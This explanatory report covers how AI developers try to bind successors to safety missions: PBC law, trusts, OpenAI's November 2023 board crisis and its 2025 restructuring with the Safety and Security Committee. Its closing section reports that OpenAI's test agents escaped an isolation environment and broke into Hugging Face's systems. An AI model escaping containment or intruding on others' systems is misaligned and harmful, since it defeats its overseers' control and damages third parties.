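# How AI developers can keep a safety mission when their leaders change

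## The problem of binding successors, and the legal tools for it

A founding commitment is a promise about purpose or safety that an organization's founders intend to bind their successors. Several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began with one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to advance AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, named the responsible development of advanced AI as a public benefit in its 2021 founding documents. Both have since raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, and both will one day have leaders who did not make the original promise. Charitable foundations and mission-controlled companies have faced the same problem for generations, and AI companies have borrowed many of their legal tools.

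Such a promise is weak partly because it is made to no one in particular. A bank can sue to recover a loan, but when a founder promises to protect humanity, no specific person is owed the promise. Once the founder leaves, successors who never made the promise decide how far to honor it. Founders can also often turn down money more easily than their successors can, because they have large stakes and a reputation tied to the mission. A hired chief executive answers to a board, and a new owner has just paid a price based on a certain level of profit.

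Successors usually also acquire the power to amend the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that it files with a US state. Directors and shareholders can change it without asking the people who wrote it. Anthropic changed its stated aim early on. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the 2021 certificate committed the company to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later certificates, the aim is humanity's long-term benefit. No one outside the company had to consent to that change. It was made while the founders were in charge, and nothing suggests bad faith.

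Successors should arguably keep some of this freedom, because founders make mistakes. OpenAI's founders concluded within a few years that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. If the charter had forbidden outside investment, the laboratory might have kept its mission but become irrelevant. Founders also change course themselves. OpenAI's founding generation added its profit-making arm, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds no easy answer to whether they were ever really committed to safe development. A good mechanism therefore has to block changes that are merely convenient while allowing necessary ones, which is harder than blocking all changes.

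### Executives, boards and owners

Succession can mean a new chief executive, new directors or trustees, or new owners. Protection against one of these may do nothing against another.

A change of chief executive attracts the most attention. It is formally the easiest change to control, because the board that appoints a chief executive can dismiss one who neglects the mission. But a board may be unable to make a dismissal last, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

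Board succession matters more than executive succession, because directors choose the executives and, under Delaware's ordinary rules, must propose any change to the certificate before shareholders vote on it. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company. Many nonprofits instead have a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members choose their own successors, which keeps investors out of the selection. But after a few rounds of appointments, the founders' influence survives only if each group has picked people who think as it does, and no outsider is responsible for noticing when that stops. Some companies give board seats, or the power to fill them, to a mission guardian, which is a person or body that investors do not choose and that can put the mission ahead of investors' wishes.

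A sale or stock market listing brings in new owners, who can replace the whole board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that explains why this threatens a company even when its shareholders have consciences. Suppose a company forgoes a profitable but harmful activity. A bidder who plans to start the activity can offer a higher price for the shares and still make a profit. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who would prefer the company to avoid the activity sell. The directors foresee this and, to keep control, take up the harmful activity before any bidder appears.

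### Breach and drift

Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". Drift differs from breach, and the difference matters for every legal remedy. A breach violates a rule, as when trustees spend a restricted gift on something else or directors skip a vote that the certificate requires. It happens on a particular date, and a judge may be able to undo it if the right person sues. Mission drift is a gradual departure from a founding purpose, with or without a breach. For example, a developer might give its safety team a fifth of its computing power in the first year, a tenth in the third and a fortieth in the sixth, each time for a sensible commercial reason. By then the company would be far from what its founders intended, though no one had broken a rule.

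Courts are poorly placed to deal with drift, and sometimes they have no rule to enforce. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words had no legal force, so critics who accuse Google of abandoning them can only complain.

Scholars disagree about where the pressure comes from. Hart and Zingales attribute it to shareholders and takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger at AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold valuable stakes in the business and whom it cannot do without. In early 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with capital and the computers its work depended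 on. A structure that shields a company from outside shareholders does not restrain these groups. The chapter's reading of the 2023 events at OpenAI is, by its own account, partly speculative, but the mix of roles it describes has spread. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also announced a private sale of about $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic 2026).

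In the law journal article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss reaches a similar view by distinguishing formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from the informal leverage of anyone who controls money, computing power or know-how that a company needs. Even guardians who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss also doubts that disinterested outsiders are always the best judges of danger, because spotting it in a complex system can take technical knowledge that founders have and outsiders lack.

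### The legal forms

A founder who wants to rely on more than successors' goodwill can choose from several legal forms. They differ mainly in who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes. It may own a profit-making company, as OpenAI's nonprofit did from 2019. Typically, only the directors and the state attorney general, who enforces charitable purposes for the public, can sue over a breach of those duties. Some states may also let donors sue, but Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, does not, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

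In a charitable trust, a founder gives property to trustees, who must use it for a charitable purpose set out in a trust document. The trustees did not write these terms and generally need a court to change them. If the purpose can no longer be carried out, a court can use its cy-près power to replace it with a similar one. For example, it might redirect a fund for patients with an extinct disease to patients with a related disease. A court can also use its power of deviation to change how trustees carry out a purpose, but not the purpose itself, for instance by letting them sell a building that the founder told them to keep.

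A purpose trust also exists to achieve a purpose, which need not be charitable, and has no named person as beneficiary. Beneficiaries normally take a bad trustee to court, so the founder of a purpose trust must appoint an enforcer to do this instead. If the founder does not, a court will appoint one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, is a purpose trust.

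Special voting shares let an ordinary company separate votes from money. Supervoting shares, which founders usually hold, carry more votes than ordinary shares, so they protect a mission as long as the holder stays and still believes in it. A company can also give a guardian a share with votes but no claim on profits. Anthropic has done both. Ortutay reports that the founders have a 50.1 percent voting majority and that the trust has a single share, which it cannot sell. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) reads them as passing control to the trust once enough founders have left. Companies may limit a guardian with a failsafe, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the guardian's powers.

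### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware introduced the form on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's online law casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The text does not rank the three. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit.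 The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but the board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the company has to publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, at which 2 percent comes to about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83 six months later, $2 million bought roughly 24,000 shares, which a small fund or a determined campaign group could afford. Listing has thus made it possible for many more people to meet the ownership threshold, though they would still have to meet the other conditions for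 shareholder suits and then overcome the deference to directors.

Weiss reports no suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's social mission. The more likely reason is that few shareholders would sue a company for putting profit ahead of its mission, since they benefit from the profit, though boards may have kept their promises.

It has become easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Until 2020, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares to become a conventional company, and a conventional company needed the same to become a PBC. Delaware's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), signed that July, removed both requirements. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020), a law firm's summary, explains that a majority of the outstanding shares now suffices in either direction. Veeva Systems, a publicly traded software company, converted to a PBC in 2021.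 JD Supra notes that a majority is only the default and that a company's certificate can require more. Founders who want PBC status to survive a hostile majority have to write a higher threshold into the certificate while they still have the votes, or give a guardian a veto.

The PBC form helps a mission most when someone wants to buy the company. Directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term shareholder value, and Weiss thinks the PBC adds little for them. But when a board sells a company for cash, its shareholders will have no stake in the company's long-term value, and Delaware law generally requires the board to seek the best price. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. PBC directors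 may consider whether a buyer would be a bad owner and refuse the offer, but the law will seldom require them to.

### The developers since 2014

- 2014: Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded four years earlier.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. A partnership with Microsoft followed.
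- 2021: Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic. Press reports linked their departure to worries about how OpenAI balanced safety and profit.
- 2023: Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- 2025: In October OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company, which became a PBC with conventional stock. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object.
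- 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. Anthropic put the gross proceeds of the public offering at about $93.5 billion.

### Five questions

Organizations with similar founding language can protect it very unequally. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. What text binds the successors? A certificate or trust document has legal force. A motto has none, and a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them, may have little.
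2. Who picks the successors? The answer may differ for executives, directors and owners, and it may change when the founders die or sell.
3. Who can enforce the promise? An enforcer needs standing, and also a reason to use it and the money to see a case through.
4. Who can amend the promise? A strict duty offers little protection if the people it restrains can repeal it by a simple majority.
5. What happened under pressure? Employees who can resign together, or a supplier who can switch off the computers, appear nowhere in a certificate of incorporation, and the extent of their power becomes clear only in a dispute.

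## OpenAI in November 2023: a nonprofit board removes its chief executive

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday, they had agreed to reinstate him, and most of them had agreed to leave the board.

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the board's chair and OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner (an AI researcher at Georgetown University), Tasha McCauley (a management scientist at the RAND Corporation) and Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer website Quora).

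On paper these six people had almost complete control. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the board's legal powers in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a working paper which argues that people charged with protecting a mission can do too much as well as too little. Only directors could elect or remove a director. Through intermediate entities, the board also controlled the for-profit company that employed the staff and took investors' money. Microsoft owned 49 percent of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no vote on the board. OpenAI had told every investor in writing that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter find no duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors to serve the mission.

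### The five days

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo made up a majority of the six-member board. At noon on November 17 they told Altman on a video call that he was being removed as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call and resigned the same day in protest. In a public statement the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

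Microsoft publicly promised to work with Murati, but according to Fried and Reiter, it privately pressed hard for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial in 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while making contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. The difference may have mattered little to the directors, since a plan to hire their staff put pressure on them even without a demand.

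Meanwhile, OpenAI's senior managers were arguing with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner and remembered it as blunter. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but had not thought it true that week.

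On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new research team, and it assured all of OpenAI's employees that they could have jobs at Microsoft too. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had backed the dismissal three days earlier and publicly said he regretted it.

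The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22, and Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, and the other directors stepped down.

### What the directors objected to

The board's statement left much unexplained, and many journalists attributed the removal to a struggle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it, an account that the former directors' testimony in 2026 supports only in part. According to Fortune (2026), Toner said there was no single cause and described a pattern in Altman's conduct involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. The board's structure worked only if executives kept the directors informed. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic"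 that its structure could resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

Two of those executives supplied much of the case against Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence and had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). At the request of the three directors from outside the company, he turned the evidence into a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it only to them. Sutskever said in his deposition that if Altman had known of the discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear.

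Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and one of the complaints was about a safety check. Murati testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When she was asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever got his account of the safety review from Murati and never asked Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. In the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. According to ABC7 News, Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

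The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. In their view, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also criticized the board for acting in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the complaints.

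The review and the testimony conflict less than they appear to, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's word cannot be sure that a safety review took place, whatever it thinks of the product. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said at the trial that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about it, the board could not accept that even if the model proved safe. Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove.

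### Why legal control did not decide the outcome

The directors reversed the dismissal themselves, although they still had the legal power to let it stand. No court or regulator overruled them, and no investor had the votes to do so.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* largely attributes this to how AI startups pay people. Young companies seldom have enough cash for scarce engineers, so they pay partly in equity. Employees who live on a salary want a stable employer and have some reason to welcome caution, but those whose shares may be worth millions gain more from risk and speed. Fear of unemployment might restrain them in another industry, but OpenAI's staff could find new work almost at once. These superstakeholders could also cripple the company by walking out, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.

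In November 2023, OpenAI employees were expecting to sell shares soon, in the deal that eventually closed the following February. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of purchases of employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. In a mass resignation, the first people to leave usually take most of the risk. Microsoft's offer then removed that difficulty, because everyone could go to the same employer and work for the same boss.

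The staff letter is poor evidence of motive, however, because an employee protecting a fortune and an employee angry at an unexplained decision would both have signed. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them of "an evil coup". Sutskever, who held a great deal of equity, said under oath that he had not been concerned about losing it. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* gives his reason for supporting Altman's return: "I didn't want it to be destroyed". The equity argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why hardly anyone had a reason not to sign.

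Microsoft's power over OpenAI was easier to see. Much of its investment was probably credits for using its computers, and no other supplier could have replaced that capacity in a weekend. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

Weiss treats the episode as an example of informal leverage, which takes several forms in startups. OpenAI's directors faced all of them within five days. Venture capital funds pay out their money in stages, so a company that is running short has to keep them content. It can look for other backers, but they will wonder why the existing ones refused. A large technology company can apply the same pressure with computing power and training data. Founders have leverage when employees and investors joined because of them, and a threat to quit can endanger the business as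 much as a threat to withhold funds.

Weiss uses a numerical example to show why good intentions do not remove the problem. Suppose a guardian who cares only about society controls a startup with one unreleased product. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society but make it less profitable. The startup cannot survive without its investor's money, and the investor threatens to let it fail unless it releases the product immediately.

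- If the product is worth 5 to society without the feature, the guardian releases it, because 5 is better than the nothing that would follow from failure. Society loses the extra 10.
- If it is worth −5 without the feature, the guardian lets the company fail. Society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature.
- If it is worth −15 without the feature, it would do harm even with it, so the guardian refuses in any case and the threat changes nothing.

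A guardian who never gave way would have to turn down the first bargain too, and society would be worse off for it.

OpenAI's directors were in a harder position than this guardian. In the example, a company that fails releases nothing. If OpenAI had collapsed, Altman and most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. Toner's remark about destroying the company makes sense if destroying it would stop dangerous work, but that was no longer likely after Microsoft's offer.

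### Whether the board or the structure failed

There is a good case that the directors lost because of how they acted. They surprised their most important partner and never gave the staff a detailed explanation. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor and called the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The board's first choice of interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet within three days she was asking for him to return. Sutskever himself said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

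On this reading the structure was sound. It let four people dismiss a powerful founder they did not trust, over the objections of investors who had put in billions, and WilmerHale agreed that they had the authority. A better-prepared board with the same powers might have made the dismissal last by choosing a successor willing to defend it and publishing enough evidence for employees to judge it themselves.

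Some of the mistakes were hard to avoid, though. A longer inquiry or an early word to Microsoft would have given Altman time to organize, as Sutskever feared. A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff. Better conduct would have improved the directors' chances, but they would still have faced pressure from Microsoft, which owned the servers, and from employees, who had valuable shares at stake. Although the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, they had no workable plan for running OpenAI without him.

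### The board that followed

After the attempt to remove Altman failed, only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had voted for it. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer, which it gave up later in 2024. Weiss reports that Musk's original complaint alleged that Altman had picked the new directors and Microsoft had approved them.

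None of this required a change in the nonprofit's rules. The board still chose its own members, even though employees and a business partner had forced most of the old directors out.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not seem to have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to dissolve Campbell's team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. Sutskever and Murati left and founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they intended, though they acknowledge that the affair may only have sped up those two departures. The nonprofit kept its control through the 2025 restructuring, so a later board could dismiss a chief executive again, but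 it would face employees whose shares are worth far more.

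## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its promises to two states

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up most of its control over the business and received about a quarter of the company's shares. It kept the power to choose the company's directors and to stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware in writing that it would preserve these powers. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had wider authority, but it had not given any official a similar list of terms to enforce.

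### What changed in October 2025

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could put the mission ahead of profit in any decision about the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a much smaller role for it. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the change, the plan would have given the nonprofit no more say than any other minority shareholder.

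Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to help. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

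The final deal gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it lost its claim to profits above the caps on what investors could earn. It also lost the right OpenAI had once given it to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

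The mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security. In other matters, such as lobbying, the company's directors may balance it against shareholders' interests, as any PBC's directors may. Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant could make the Foundation's directors less willing to delay a model, because it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth.

### What OpenAI promised

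The terms are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms as a condition of not objecting to the deal. The memorandum abbreviates the nonprofit as "NFP".

**Directors.** As long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, its board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. Its power to remove them is not described as "sole", and Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. These shareholders cannot choose the replacements, but they could use the vote to punish directors they thought too devoted to the mission.

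The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, a decision "in the control of the NFP Board", which is the Foundation's own board. The memorandum therefore gives the mission less protection from a future Foundation board than it gives the Foundation from the company.

**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission", which means ignoring shareholders' profits and everything else. This is far stricter than the balancing Delaware requires of other public benefit corporations (PBCs). It would be hard to enforce, though, because a court would have to establish what directors were thinking. Directors who wanted to release a model early for the revenue could argue that the mission required it, since useful products benefit humanity. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues", except to include the work of the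 Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework would permit release. The details of its authority are in a board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published.

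The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

**Notice.** The Foundation must give California "at least 21 days' prior written notice" before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. This requirement gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto the proposal.

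The company must issue "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation.

OpenAI also agreed that the company would publish its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the commitment is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and argued that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

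The memorandum has no end date and "can only be terminated upon written consent of both Parties", so a new chief executive or board cannot withdraw from it alone. But a later attorney general could agree to end it or lose interest in it. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge decides the remedy.

### Trying to weaken the SSC

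If a new chief executive in 2030 thought the SSC delayed too many releases and wanted to weaken it, the obstacles would depend on how they tried to do it.

| Step | Who must agree | What California must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the SSC's power to halt releases | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Amend the contract behind the SSC's approval right | The company and the Foundation | OpenAI must send the amendment "promptly" |
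| Change the company's mission or reduce the Class N rights | The Foundation's board | At least 21 days' written notice |
| Appoint more lenient SSC members | The Foundation's board | Nothing |
| Bring fewer decisions to the SSC, or bring them late | Nobody | Nothing |

The chief executive cannot reduce the SSC's formal powers alone, because the committee belongs to the Foundation. If the Foundation's board agreed to reduce them, it would have to give California "advance notice" of any material change. The 21-day rule does not cover this case, so the Foundation might satisfy the wording by sending a letter the day before the change.

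Giving notice might not be enough for the board to abolish the SSC's power to halt releases. OpenAI promised that the SSC "will continue to have the authority" to require safety measures. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI may adjust this power after giving notice but may not remove it without the state's agreement. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a duty to announce changes makes sense only if OpenAI is free to make them. The text supports both readings, and no court has ruled on which is correct.

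A patient chief executive who wanted to weaken safety oversight would leave the formal powers in place. The company could instead interpret "safety decision" narrowly, or send the SSC long documents shortly before a launch. The SSC's chair receives whatever safety information the company's board receives, so if executives hide a problem from the board, the chair won't learn of it from them either. The Foundation has one strong defense, which is that the company must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But the Foundation's directors have to request this help, and most of them also run the company.

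California could sue over a missing notice or a broken promise, and that case would be fairly simple. Delaware's attorney general could sue on behalf of the beneficiaries. The Foundation could sue the company for breaking their contract, or to enforce the PBC's balancing duty, since it easily meets the ownership threshold for doing so. A dissenting Foundation director might also be able to sue, but employees and members of the public generally could not.

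If lenient appointments and late paperwork merely weakened the SSC, an attorney general would have to discover the decline and prove that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. OpenAI's executives must be available to meet with California's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, but they would be unlikely to volunteer that they had stopped consulting the SSC.

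### The SSC's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that no one had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging in its review of OpenAI's record under the agreements.

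OpenAI has not said which models these were, why the SSC wanted to delay them or for how long. One or both requests may predate the memorandum, since the SSC already had its powers in September 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked them for a major sacrifice. Still, the testimony is a counterexample to the broadest criticism of AI companies' structures. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, concludes that the leading developers end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Delaying a release usually goes against a company's financial interest, and on Kolter's account OpenAI accepted at least two delays.

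The committee has few resources of its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive by September 2026. When Musk's lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer left out the Foundation's duty to check the company's work, though he had been asked about research, which the Foundation does not need to do.

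### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Critics told CalMatters at the time that the nonprofit controlled the company in name only. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers.

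On September 9, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment came about six weeks before the one-year deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the year, treats it as a public relations move after a summer of bad news. The timing is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway. Christiano also has the kind of safety experience that Rosie Campbell thought the board lacked after 2023.

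Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now have no duties to the company's shareholders. The other nine must act for the mission when they meet as the Foundation's board, and for the company, including its investors, when they meet as the company's board. OpenAI promised that they would receive annual training on the difference. This may help a conscientious director notice the conflict, but most of the Foundation's directors would still not be independent of the company.

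The overlap also affects who could dismiss a chief executive. The memorandum does not cover this, but *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a report on the trial documents by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, describes bylaws adopted in October 2025 that require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to agree to a dismissal. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the company's board consists of the nine shared directors, eight are not employees, and six of those eight would have to vote for dismissal. Kolter and Christiano, whose only loyalty is to the mission, would have no vote. The Foundation could replace company directors who refused to act, but that would take a majority of its own board, and most of its members would be voting on their own seats.

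Directors' outside investments are another concern. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, although Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, called these ties "evidence of self-dealing" in a May 2026 letter to Bonta. Owning shares in a supplier does not by itself prove wrongdoing, but the coalition argues that the holdings were large enough to require disclosure under OpenAI's own policy and a special approval procedure under California law.

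The memorandum is of limited help here because, although a majority of the company's directors must be independent, the company's board decides who qualifies. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a coalition asked Bonta that same month to examine whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight and to commission an outside valuation of its assets before any stock market listing.

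### The missing word and the missing report

Around the time of the restructuring, OpenAI removed the reference to safety from its mission statement, which had described AI that "safely" benefits humanity. *OpenAI Report Card* links this change to the closure of four safety teams over about two years.

The deletion is probably not a breach. OpenAI promised to keep the mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation", and that promise doesn't cover summaries of the mission elsewhere. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the official mission in the months that followed. The shorter wording may still influence how new employees and directors understand their jobs, and the company could begin to drift from its mission this way without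 amending it.

The first annual report is a clearer test because anyone can check whether OpenAI has published it. OpenAI had not done so by early September 2026, and no report appears to have come out since. If the year runs from the restructuring, the report was due in late October. But the memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has intervened and what staff it has. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping most of its other promises.

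### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment designed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI realized its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

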